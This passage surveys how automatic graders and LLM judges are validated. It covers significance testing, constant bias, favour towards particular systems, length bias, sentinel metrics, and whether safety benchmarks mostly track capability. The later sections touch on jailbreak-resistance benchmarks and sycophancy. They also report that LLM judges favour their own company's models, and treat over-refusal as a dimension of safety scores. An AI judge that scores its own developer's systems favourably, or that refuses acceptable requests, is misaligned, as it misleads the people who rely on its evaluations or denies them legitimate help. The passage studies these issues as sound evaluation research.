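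In 2025, Lavie and colleagues used PERM-BOTH to compare 45 graders on the 14 language pairs with reference translations. SPA divided the graders into 20 clusters and pairwise accuracy divided them into only 10, even though the two measures gave nearly the same scores. Claude 4, for example, scored 0.833 on SPA and 0.839 on pairwise accuracy, but it was in the second cluster under SPA and shared the first with GPT-4.1 under pairwise accuracy.

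Thompson and colleagues had seen the same pattern in earlier WMT data. On average, SPA gave 31% more significant differences and 40% more clusters. They argue that rounding each pair to right or wrong adds noise, and that SPA removes it.

They also tested how the choice of systems affects the ranking of graders. When they randomly left out some of the translation systems, the ranking changed less under SPA than under pairwise accuracy in all six datasets. This suggests that SPA makes better use of a small set of systems. However, the smaller sets came from the same year's systems, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rankings would hold for a new generation of systems.

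The 20 clusters are weaker evidence, because PERM-BOTH mostly measures uncertainty from the test items. Lavie and colleagues also recomputed the results on a selected set of translation systems, because they were concerned that some systems had been optimized for graders' scores. On all systems, a grader called mr7.2.1 scored 0.760 and was three clusters above COMET-22, which scored 0.709. On the selected systems, the two were in the same cluster, and COMET-22 scored slightly higher (0.770 versus 0.761).

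A measure isn't better just because it finds more significant differences between graders. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that Pearson's r separated more pairs of graders than SPA on all six WMT datasets they tested. On Japanese–English, for example, it separated 389 of 595 pairs, compared with 338 for SPA. But a single outlier system can inflate Pearson's r, which is partly why WMT stopped using it. The researchers caution that their own measure, which separated even more pairs, can't replace the others because it measures something different.

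Gao and colleagues (2024) used PERM-BOTH to compare all pairs of 32 graders. Agreement measures that pool every output distinguished the graders best, and system-level measures did worst. A team choosing a grader to rank systems still needs to measure system-level agreement, even if that distinguishes fewer graders.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If five graders were equally good and the ten pairwise tests between them were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 40%.

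The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten tests at the 0.05 level, each needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below, even if the tests are related. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same guarantee. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

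Researchers also have to decide which tests to count together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Deutsch and colleagues corrected separately for each grader's comparisons with the others. When they corrected for all the comparisons on a dataset at once, only a few results changed.

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of systems needed. With ten comparisons, a Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, which a test that swaps whole systems can reach only if there are at least eight systems. The 45 graders at WMT 2025 form 990 pairs, so the threshold would be about 0.00005 and the test would need at least 15 systems. Measuring p-values that small would also take about 20,000 shuffles, whereas WMT uses up to 1,000 and tests each pair at 0.05.

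Correcting for multiple comparisons can't fix a test that leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of systems. In the example with four systems and 400 test items, PERM-BOTH gave a p-value of 0.000000008, although the two graders disagreed about only one pair of systems. That result would still be significant after correcting for 990 comparisons, or even for a million.

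## Which errors more test items remove, and which they do not

Grader Y in the last example reversed systems B and C at every sample size. Adding test items only made it clearer that the reversal was not due to chance. Other errors do shrink with more test items.

A grader's average score for a system can differ from the human average for three reasons. The chosen items may happen to be ones on which the grader is too generous or too harsh (item noise). The human ratings are scattered too, because people disagree and make slips (human noise). Finally, the grader may consistently overrate or underrate that system (constant favour or disfavour). With M test items and one human rating per output, the average squared gap is

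b² + v²/M + h²/M

Here b is the constant favour, v is how much the grader's error varies from item to item, and h is how far a single rating typically differs from the average that many raters would give. Only the last two terms contain M.

Suppose a grader overrates system B by 4 points on a 100-point scale but scores system A without bias. System B is really 2 points worse than system A, with v = 20 and h = 25. The last column assumes that this quality gap is the same on every item and that the grader's item noise is independent for the two systems.

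| Test items | Item noise | Human noise | Constant favour | Typical gap for B | Chance that the grader ranks A above B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 36% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 24% |
| 400 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.0 | under 0.1% |

With 25 items, noise sometimes cancels out the grader's favouritism and it gets the order right by luck, but with 10,000 items it is wrong almost every time. A significance test on its scores would then strongly support the wrong conclusion. A grader that overrates every system by 4 points still puts them in the right order, because only differences in how much it favours each system affect the ranking.

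### One favoured system among five or fifty

If a grader moves one system up k places and keeps the others in the correct order, k pairs become discordant and tau falls by 4k/(N(N − 1)). The table shows the effect when the favoured system is really the worst. In the last column, the systems' true scores are evenly spaced from 40 to 80, and the grader adds 15 points to the worst system's score.

| Systems | Pairs | τ if the worst system moves to first place | τ if the worst system gains 15 points |
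|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

When the worst of fifty systems gets the extra 15 points, it passes 18 others, but tau hardly changes. Among five systems, it passes only one, yet tau falls by 0.2.

A small study can also miss the problem. If a grader favours one system in ten, a random sample of five systems will include no favoured system 59% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a sample of fifty. A study of five systems therefore tends to make such a grader look either faultless or much worse than it is. A study of fifty gives a steadier tau, but even a tau of 0.97 does not guarantee that the grader scores any particular system fairly.

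### When a steady grader beats a small human study

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how much each kind of error contributes in practice, using 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT 2016 to 2019 and 136 pairs of summarization systems from SummEval. They simulated repeats of each evaluation by redrawing outputs and ratings 10,000 times, and split the share of wrongly ordered pairs into three parts.

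| Grader | Pairs ordered differently from humans | Part from human noise | Part from constant bias | Part from the grader's item noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, translation | 10.2% | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| BLEU, translation | 14.1% | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| ROUGE, summarization | 29.6% | −0.6 | 29.4 | 0.8 |

The human part can be negative because a noisy human ranking sometimes agrees with a grader's mistake. Constant bias accounts for most of the error in every row. For the translation graders, unlimited test items and noiseless human ratings would have lowered the error rate by only one or two percentage points.

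Human rankings were not perfectly repeatable either. In the simulation, two repeats of the translation evaluation ordered 6.5% of pairs differently. Even a grader that ordered every pair correctly would have disagreed with the human ranking on 4.7% of pairs, a tau of about 0.91.

Two things make human averages vary. Some of a system's outputs are better than others, and people rate the same output differently. To separate them, Wei and Jia imagined a perfect annotator who always gives an output the average score that many people would give it:

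variance of a human rating = variance of the perfect annotator's scores + average scatter of ratings for the same output

One study found that BERTScore was about as accurate at ordering pairs of systems as a human study with 600 ratings per system, or 300 from a perfect annotator. By this comparison, rater disagreement made up about half of the variance in the human ratings. The rest would remain even with perfect annotators, because the outputs themselves vary.

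A biased grader can therefore rank two systems more reliably than a small human study. Suppose system A is 2 points better than system B and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. A human study with 100 ratings of each system ranks B above A 29% of the time, and one with 600 ratings of each does so 8% of the time. With enough test items, a grader that overrates B by 1 point relative to A gets the order right every time, while one that overrates B by 3 points gets it wrong every time.

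Human studies are least reliable when the systems being compared are close in quality. Wei and Jia calculate that reliably detecting a 1-point difference would take at least 10,000 ratings from the perfect annotator, while the top five Chinese–English systems at WMT 2019 were within 3 points of one another. They also describe a WMT 2020 case in which most automated graders disagreed with the human evaluation of two systems, and a second human evaluation agreed with the graders.

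The comparison with 600 ratings averages over many pairs, so it does not show whether BERTScore is right about any particular pair. The difference in BERTScore was also significant for over half of the pairs whose human ratings did not differ significantly. This shows its scores were steady, but a constant bias can also produce a significant difference.

The analysis also assumes that the human ratings are unbiased. Most came from crowdworkers and researchers, and Wei and Jia note that professional linguists are more sensitive to details of language. In an earlier WMT, asking raters about grammar instead of meaning changed the ranking of the systems.

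### Measuring the favour towards each system

A grader's score should mean the same thing whichever system produced the output. XCOMET, a trained grader that agreed best with people at WMT 2023, did not meet this standard. Human raters gave a perfect translation 0 and subtracted points for errors. Among Chinese–English translations that XCOMET scored at 0.7, those from the system that people ranked first had an average human score of −5.2, and those from the system ranked last averaged −10.2.

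That comparison comes from von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, who estimate the favour towards each system as follows:

1. Pool the outputs of all the systems and fit a rising curve that gives the average human score for each grader score.
2. Use the curve to convert a system's grader scores to the human scale, and average them.
3. Subtract the system's actual human average. The result is its expected deviation, which is positive if the grader overrates the system.
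4. Subtract the smallest expected deviation from the largest. The researchers call this number SysDep.

The table shows six of the 15 Chinese–English systems:

| System | Human average | Human rank | XCOMET rank | Expected deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 | 1 | 2 | −0.82 |
| ONLINE-A | −3.79 | 6 | 8 | −0.03 |
| ONLINE-Y | −3.79 | 7 | 6 | +0.31 |
| ONLINE-M | −5.43 | 12 | 15 | +0.53 |
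| ANVITA | −6.08 | 13 | 13 | +1.48 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 | 15 | 12 | +2.00 |

XCOMET's SysDep was 2.82. It reversed only 10 of the 105 pairs, for a tau of 0.81, but a system's change in rank did not reliably show whether XCOMET had overrated or underrated it. XCOMET scored ONLINE-A almost exactly right, yet ONLINE-A lost two places because XCOMET overrated two close competitors. ONLINE-M fell three places even though XCOMET overrated it, because XCOMET overrated the three systems below it by much more.

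SysDep is a flawed measure of favouritism because it can be high even when a grader treats all systems alike. If a grader's scores for single outputs are noisy, the fitted curve pulls every system towards the overall average, so weak systems appear overrated and strong ones underrated. If the scores contain no information about quality, the curve is flat and SysDep equals the range of the human averages, which is 4.47 for these systems. BLEU's SysDep of 4.23 may therefore mostly reflect how poorly BLEU scores single translations.

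A pull towards the average can't explain all of XCOMET's deviations. ONLINE-A and ONLINE-Y had almost the same human average but different deviations. From ONLINE-M to ANVITA, the human average falls by 0.65 points but the deviation rises by 0.95, and such a pull can't raise the deviation by more than the human average falls.

von Däniken and colleagues also checked whether random variation could produce such values. They split each system's ratings in half ten times, treated the halves as separate systems and computed SysDep for them. For Chinese–English and Hebrew–English, every grader's value was below the lowest value between real systems. For English–German, where only 460 segments per system had human ratings, the result was less clear.

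### Accurate on single answers, wrong about systems

Suppose people prefer system A's answer to system B's on 60% of test items, and two graders each agree with people on 80% of the items. The first grader's mistakes are random, so it picks A on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of items and ranks the systems correctly. The second grader's mistakes all favour B, so it picks A on only 40% of items and ranks B first. Item-level accuracy is the same for both graders because it counts mistakes regardless of which system they favour.

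In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculate how large this error can be when each answer is either right or wrong. If a judge agrees with the human reference on a share r of a system's answers, it can overrate or underrate the system's accuracy by as much as 1 − r. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for systems whose accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 percentage points for a judge with 85% agreement.

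Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and every system it grades is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions where the judge is wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best system gets the lowest score. Real models do not follow this pattern exactly, but when the researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking changed greatly, even though 79% of those answers were correct.

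*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of judges as rankers. Its 48 judge set-ups consisted of ten language models, each prompted in four ways, and eight reward models, which are trained to score the quality of answers. The set-ups scored the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with one from Chatbot Arena.

The best set-up had a tau of 0.83. The wording of the task mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Mistral Large had a tau of 0.81 when it chose one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", but only 0.37 when the score came from the probability that it would answer "yes" when asked whether the response was good.

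Gera and colleagues also compared the judges' system rankings with their scores on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers. Judges that scored higher on RewardBench did not always rank systems better. The researchers caution that their prompts differed slightly from RewardBench's and that developers may have tuned some reward models to do well on the benchmark.

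The researchers measured a judge's bias towards a system as the average difference, across all its opponents, between its win rate according to the judge and its win rate according to people. But many judges exaggerate real differences between systems. Where people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. This exaggeration makes strong systems look favoured and weak ones look disfavoured without changing their order, so the researchers fitted a curve to each judge's win rates and removed the effect.

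Large biases remained, and most judges shared many of them. Most judges strongly favoured Athene-70B and often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Tau was lower in set-ups where bias varied more from system to system (a correlation of −0.56 across the 48 set-ups).

Judges favoured their own answers less consistently. Llama 3 70B significantly favoured its own under three of the four prompts, and GPT-4o mini did not significantly favour its own under any.

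The human votes and the judges' scores came from different sets of prompts. Gera and colleagues consider the sets similar enough to compare, but some of the apparent bias could come from systems doing better on one set than on the other.

### Five judges and nine systems

Han and Kim avoided this problem by having five LLM judges compare the answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles that people had already voted on. The battles covered nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairs. Each judge saw every battle twice, once with the answers in each order, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Han and Kim preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results.

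The researchers had predicted that judges would agree poorly with voters on single battles but still rank the systems well, with a median tau above 0.8. Judges did agree poorly with voters on single battles, but their median tau was 0.67, with individual judges ranging from 0.17 to 0.89.

In the table, kappa is agreement on single battles, corrected for chance. Voters preferred one system by a clear margin in 23 pairs, and the fourth column counts the pairs among these for which no sample size up to 100 verdicts reproduced the voters' preference at least 95% of the time. The last column shows how much more a judge favoured its own company's systems than other companies' systems, relative to voters, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0.

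| Judge | Kappa | τ | Pairs without a stable match, of 23 | Favour towards own company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 | +0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | +0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 | +0.17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 | −0.04 |

The fourth column shows the effect of constant bias. Flash-Lite and Haiku matched the voters' preference on 22 of the 23 pairs with 25 verdicts each, while the votes needed samples of 50 or more on eight pairs. These two judges were less noisy than individual voters. The other three judges failed on between a quarter and 70% of the pairs because their win rates were too close to 50% or on the wrong side of it.

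Asking the same judge again doesn't remove a constant error either. *Reliability without Validity* found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again but strongly preferred answers in a particular position. Showing each pair in both orders can cancel that preference, but not a preference for a particular system.

Tau on nine systems could not show whether a judge favoured one company's systems, as the section on chance explained, but the breakdown by company did. Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems, which voters had ranked in the last three places. The Opus and Sonnet judges ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.

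Flash-Lite had the largest preference for its own company's systems and still tied for the highest tau. Voters had ranked Google's two systems first and fourth, so favouring them mostly agreed with the voters' ranking. If Google's systems had been weak, the same preference would probably have lowered tau.

### What a second judge added

Someone without human votes might trust a conclusion more if a judge from another company reaches it too. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper judges on the 23 pairs where the voters had a statistically significant preference.

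| Judges that had to reach the same significant conclusion | Pairs with a conclusion | Conclusions that matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

Requiring two judges to agree raised the average share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%, as the researchers had predicted. But the whole gain came from removing Luna's mistakes, and combinations with Luna left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite gained nothing from each other because they were wrong about the same pair. Without human votes, a user can't tell whether two agreeing judges are both well aligned with people or one of them is poorly aligned, as Luna is. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than that of the best single judges.

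The three cheaper judges also tended to disagree with voters on the same battles. In the 2,351 battles where none of them declared a tie, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, the rate would have been 3.5%.

This looks like a shared bias, but Han and Kim warn that each battle had only one vote from one user. If that user chose an answer that most readers would consider worse, all competent judges would disagree with the vote. The data cannot separate the two explanations, but voter noise probably played a substantial part, because the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion when the researchers combined the votes for each pair of systems.

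The votes also measure preference, not correctness, so the poorer agreement of the larger Claude judges doesn't show that their verdicts were worse. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may partly explain its results. The researchers also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they say was a logistical reason.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A team can estimate a judge's bias towards a system by having people label some of the same answers, and then correct for it. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much human labelling this can save. It depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's right-or-wrong verdicts and the human ones. However many verdicts the judge adds, n human labels are worth at most

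n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. Their main theorem says that if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the system itself is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore at best double the value of the human labels.

The saving can be much smaller. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge agrees with the human labels on 900 of the answers. The judge might catch 45 of the 100 wrong answers and reject 45 of the 900 right ones. It would then put the system's accuracy at 91%, which happens to be close to the true 90%, though the team can't know that without the human labels. Half of the answers the judge rejects are correct, so ρ² is only 0.18, and 200 human labels would be worth at most about 243.

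In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the best possible saving was less than a factor of two, often much less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving, but it was still less than a factor of two for the strongest systems.

The theorem applies to unbiased estimates from randomly chosen answers, and only when the judge is no more accurate than the system. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the system can save more. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four. Larger savings are therefore possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialized grader.

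## When a grader measures something else that ranks the same systems

Favouritism towards one system often lowers a grader's agreement with the human ranking, but another kind of error can leave agreement high. A grader may score answers mainly on something other than quality, such as length, and still rank the systems correctly because the better systems also write longer answers. Statisticians call this confounding.

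Suppose a study compares five models:

| Model | Human score | Average answer, in words | Parameters, in billions | Order of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 400 | 400 | 5th |
| B | 70 | 330 | 200 | 4th |
| C | 60 | 260 | 70 | 3rd |
| D | 50 | 190 | 30 | 2nd |
| E | 40 | 120 | 7 | 1st |

Every column gives the same order. A grader that only counted words would have a tau of 1 with the human ranking, and so would one that responded to a habit typical of large or recent models. The ranking can't show which of these the grader measures, however many test items the study uses.

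We now add model F, which is new, small and trained to answer briefly. People score it 90, its answers average 100 words, and it has 10 billion parameters.

| What the grader measures | τ on A to E | τ on A to F |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 1 |
| Release date | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 1 | 0.47 |
| Answer length | 1 | 0.33 |

If the grader's tau is still 1, length and size can't explain its ranking. Release date still can, because F is both the newest model and the best. Adding a recent but poor model would show whether the ranking follows release date or quality. Ten more models wouldn't help distinguish quality, size, release date and length if all four increased together.

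With few systems, a property unrelated to quality can also match the human ranking by coincidence, just as one of many worthless graders can do well by luck. Reversed matches count too, because a grader can reward short answers as well as long ones. With 20 such properties, there is about an 82% chance that at least one ranks five systems within one swap of adjacent systems from the human ranking or its reverse.

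Adjusting statistically for the other properties doesn't work with so few systems. A regression of the grader's scores on quality, length, size and release date has five coefficients, including the constant, so it can generally fit any scores for five systems perfectly. More systems help only if the properties don't all rise together. They often do, so confounding can survive in much larger studies.

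### Copying mistaken for accuracy

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) reports a clear case among 16 news summarizers. It compares FactCC and DAE, two graders trained to detect hallucinations (claims that the source article doesn't support), with a simple measure called density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. A summary that copies a lot rarely invents anything, but density can't distinguish an accurate summary from an inaccurate one that copies just as much.

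The researchers computed pairwise accuracy for all the systems, then for a group that copied little (density below 30) and that people had rated above 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy.

| Grader | All systems | Accurate systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| Grader trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Density, which measures only how much a summary copies from its source, worked as well as either trained grader. On individual summaries, DAE, one of those graders, correlated at 0.76 with density but only 0.38 with human scores.

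The low figures in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. The group contains only some of the 16 systems, and their human scores are all similar, which makes them hard for any grader to rank. The last row is more informative because it shows that better rankings within the group were possible. For that row, the researchers trained a grader together with a second component that predicted density from the grader's internal representation of the text, and they adjusted the representation so that the predictions failed. This grader ordered 59% of the close pairs correctly, compared with 28% for the same model trained without that step, so relying less on copying seems to have helped.

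### Graders denied the information they need

The researchers could identify density in advance as something a grader might be measuring. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more general check called sentinel metrics. These are graders trained on human scores of translations but not given information that the task requires. One is given only the translation, so it can judge fluency but not whether the meaning is right. Another is given only the source text, and a third only the reference translation. If such a grader does well in a validation, the validation rewards something other than checking the translation against its source.

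The organizers of WMT 2025 included two sentinels. Lavie and colleagues report these averages for soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), on all translation systems and on the selected set, which leaves out systems possibly tuned to graders:

| Grader | What it sees | All systems | Selected systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| COMET-22 | Source, translation and reference | 0.709 | 0.770 |
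| Output-only sentinel | Translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| COMETKiwi22 | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Source-only sentinel | Source | 0.509 | 0.495 |

The source-only sentinel gives every system the same average score because they all translate the same texts, so its SPA depends on how the software handles ties. If the software gave each tied pair a p-value of 0.5, the pair would score at least 0.5, and more when people also found the two systems close. The average would then probably be well above 0.5. The sentinel's actual SPA of 0.509 and ordinary pairwise accuracy of 0.476 look more like the result of arbitrary guesses. The baseline for SPA is therefore about 0.5, as it is for pairwise accuracy.

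COMETKiwi22, an established trained grader, scored only slightly above that baseline and below the output-only sentinel. Its system ranking provides no evidence that it gains anything from the source text, because a grader without the source did better. This doesn't prove that COMETKiwi22 ignores the source.

The output-only sentinel's score is partly legitimate, because some real failures are visible in the output alone. For instance, some systems at WMT 2025 answered in the wrong language or dialect. Lavie and colleagues measured how well graders flagged catastrophic translations using the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are correct. On translations into Bhojpuri, the output-only sentinel scored 54%, compared with 30% for COMET-22 and 78% for a second human annotator.

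Removing the possibly tuned systems raised the output-only sentinel's SPA by 0.11, more than any other grader's. Developers are unlikely to have tuned their systems to the sentinel itself, but it uses the same underlying language model as COMET-22 and was trained on similar human scores. Systems tuned to COMET may therefore have picked up features that both graders reward.

For single outputs, even the source-only sentinel can look good. Difficult sentences tend to get worse translations from every system, so a grader can predict human scores partly by recognizing difficult sentences. When Perrella and colleagues pooled all translations in Chinese–English data from WMT 2023, the sentinel ranked in the fourth significance cluster, ahead of a GPT-4-based judge in the seventh. When they compared only translations of the same text, the sentinel fell to the last cluster and the judge rose to the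 first. WMT now uses this same-text comparison for single segments.

The same data raised doubts about leading graders. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's scores (0.75) than with human scores (0.65). XCOMET-Ensemble also almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, though annotators considered many of these perfect or nearly so. The researchers acknowledge that XCOMET and the sentinels have similar designs and training data, which probably explains part of the correlation.

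Sentinels can also test measures of agreement. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) compares several such measures partly by whether they rank the sentinels low, since nobody knows the true ranking of the other graders.

### Longer answers and better chatbots

LLM judges are widely suspected of rewarding answers for their length. AlpacaEval's score is a model's win rate against one baseline model, judged by GPT-4 over 805 instructions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could change that score. GPT-4 Turbo has a win rate of 50% against its own standard answers. Telling it to be concise lowered this to 22.9%, and telling it to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

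The researchers estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ)

Here θ measures the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences in length. The last term accounts for the difficulty γ of each instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the corrected win rate.

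After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% under the same two instructions. An older version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard, and several openly available models that gave long answers fell eight or more places.

Dubois and colleagues validated the corrected scores on 38 models that also appeared in Chatbot Arena. The correction raised the scores' Spearman correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but a bootstrap comparison of the two correlations gave a p-value of 0.07. Even with 38 models, far more than most validations use, the improvement was not quite significant at the usual 5% level.

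The original score had a correlation of 0.94 even though one sentence in the prompt could move a model's win rate by 14 to 27 points. Comparing rankings therefore did little to reveal the problem. The researchers exposed it by changing the length of one model's answers, a test that works even in a study with only one model. The test isn't perfectly clean, because a shorter answer may also leave out something useful.

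The correction also has weaknesses: it assumes that people want to compare models at equal length, and it can be gamed in a new way. A developer could keep the answers that were already strong and about as long as the baseline's, and cut the rest to a few characters. The formula would then attribute the losses to shortness. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected one of 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

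Later work has been mixed. Xu and colleagues found that the corrected version had a higher tau than the uncorrected one on all pairs of models, but a lower tau on pairs less than two points apart. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* argues that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. It splits the win rate into a part that depends on length and a part that reflects qualities that don't, such as correctness. If people value the extra information, removing the whole effect of length would also remove some real quality.

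Newer judges may be less sensitive to length. *Reliability without Validity* measured the correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the verdict for 21 judges on MT-Bench, and every value was below 0.011. At that level, a difference of one standard deviation in length changes the chance of winning by about half a percentage point. But the study used only one benchmark and one grading prompt for this measurement, and a simple correlation could hide a preference for length if the longer answers in the data tended to be worse.

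### Safety scores and general capability

Safety scores usually come from two steps. A classifier or an LLM judge labels each response, for example as a refusal or as harmful, and then the benchmark reports each model's share of safe responses. Comparing the labels with human ones tests only the first step, so it doesn't show that the scores rank models by safety.

The hallucination graders described above could be compared with human scores for 16 systems. Several studies of other safety scores instead compare benchmarks with one another or with general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They weighted the benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. This score captured about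 71% of the variation. They then computed its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer its answers | 0.62 |
| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
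| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks largely followed the models' capability. The researchers warn of what they call safetywashing, in which developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

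TruthfulQA often serves as a test of honesty. If the scores roughly follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.81 between capability and TruthfulQA scores means that ranking models by capability alone puts about 81% of pairs in TruthfulQA's order. An honesty grader validated against TruthfulQA could therefore look good without measuring honesty. More capable models may really make fewer false statements, so the correlation doesn't make TruthfulQA's scores wrong, but it does make the benchmark a poor way to tell honesty from knowledge. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good either.

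Sometimes the confounding is visible in a measure's formula. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy across language models. It is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A measure that keeps only the calibration error correlated at 0.20 with accuracy.

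Even 26 models leave a lot of uncertainty. The Fisher formula used earlier for RehearsalBench gives a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.92 for TruthfulQA and −0.61 to 0.12 for GCG attacks. The GCG data therefore can't show whether more capable models resist these attacks less well or about equally well. Many benchmark papers give no such intervals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

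*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of models matters. It first found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment score across 21 models, then added more models. The intervals in the table again come from the Fisher formula.

| Models | Number | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 21 | −0.45 | −0.75 to 0.00 |
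| First addition | 6 | +0.54 | −0.54 to 0.95 |
| Second addition | 13 | +0.01 | −0.54 to 0.56 |
| All together | 40 | −0.16 | −0.45 to 0.16 |

A study of only the six models in the first addition might have found the opposite relationship, though its interval would have been too wide to rule out much. The sets differ in composition as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of models. To isolate it, researchers would need to draw many smaller sets at random from a large one, as Thompson and colleagues did with translation systems.

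Safety scores also differed between companies, even for models of similar capability. The correlation between capability and safety within a company was positive at some companies and negative at others, and it averaged near zero. Forty models from a few companies therefore provide less evidence than forty independent models would.

### Strictness mistaken for safety

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) analyzed 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same capability ranked models consistently, while those meant to measure the same safety concept did not. The safety benchmarks may still be well built, according to the paper, because a concept such as safety may have several dimensions.

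*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three dimensions in the results of 134 models on eight benchmarks. A single dimension explained only 47% of the variation, and three explained 77%. One of them was how strictly models refuse requests. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, were at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, which penalizes refusing acceptable ones, was at the other. TruthfulQA belonged to a dimension almost unrelated to strictness.

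A grader that only detected refusals would therefore rank models well on HarmBench. A model that refuses everything would serve the same purpose here as model F in the first example. It gets a perfect score on harmful requests and the worst possible score on harmless ones, so it separates strictness from the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart.

Details of the procedure can also affect the ranking. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ran five benchmarks in a crossed design and concluded that a model's scores depend on the testing protocol. The benchmarks measured concrete harms reasonably well, but not harms that depend on values or context.

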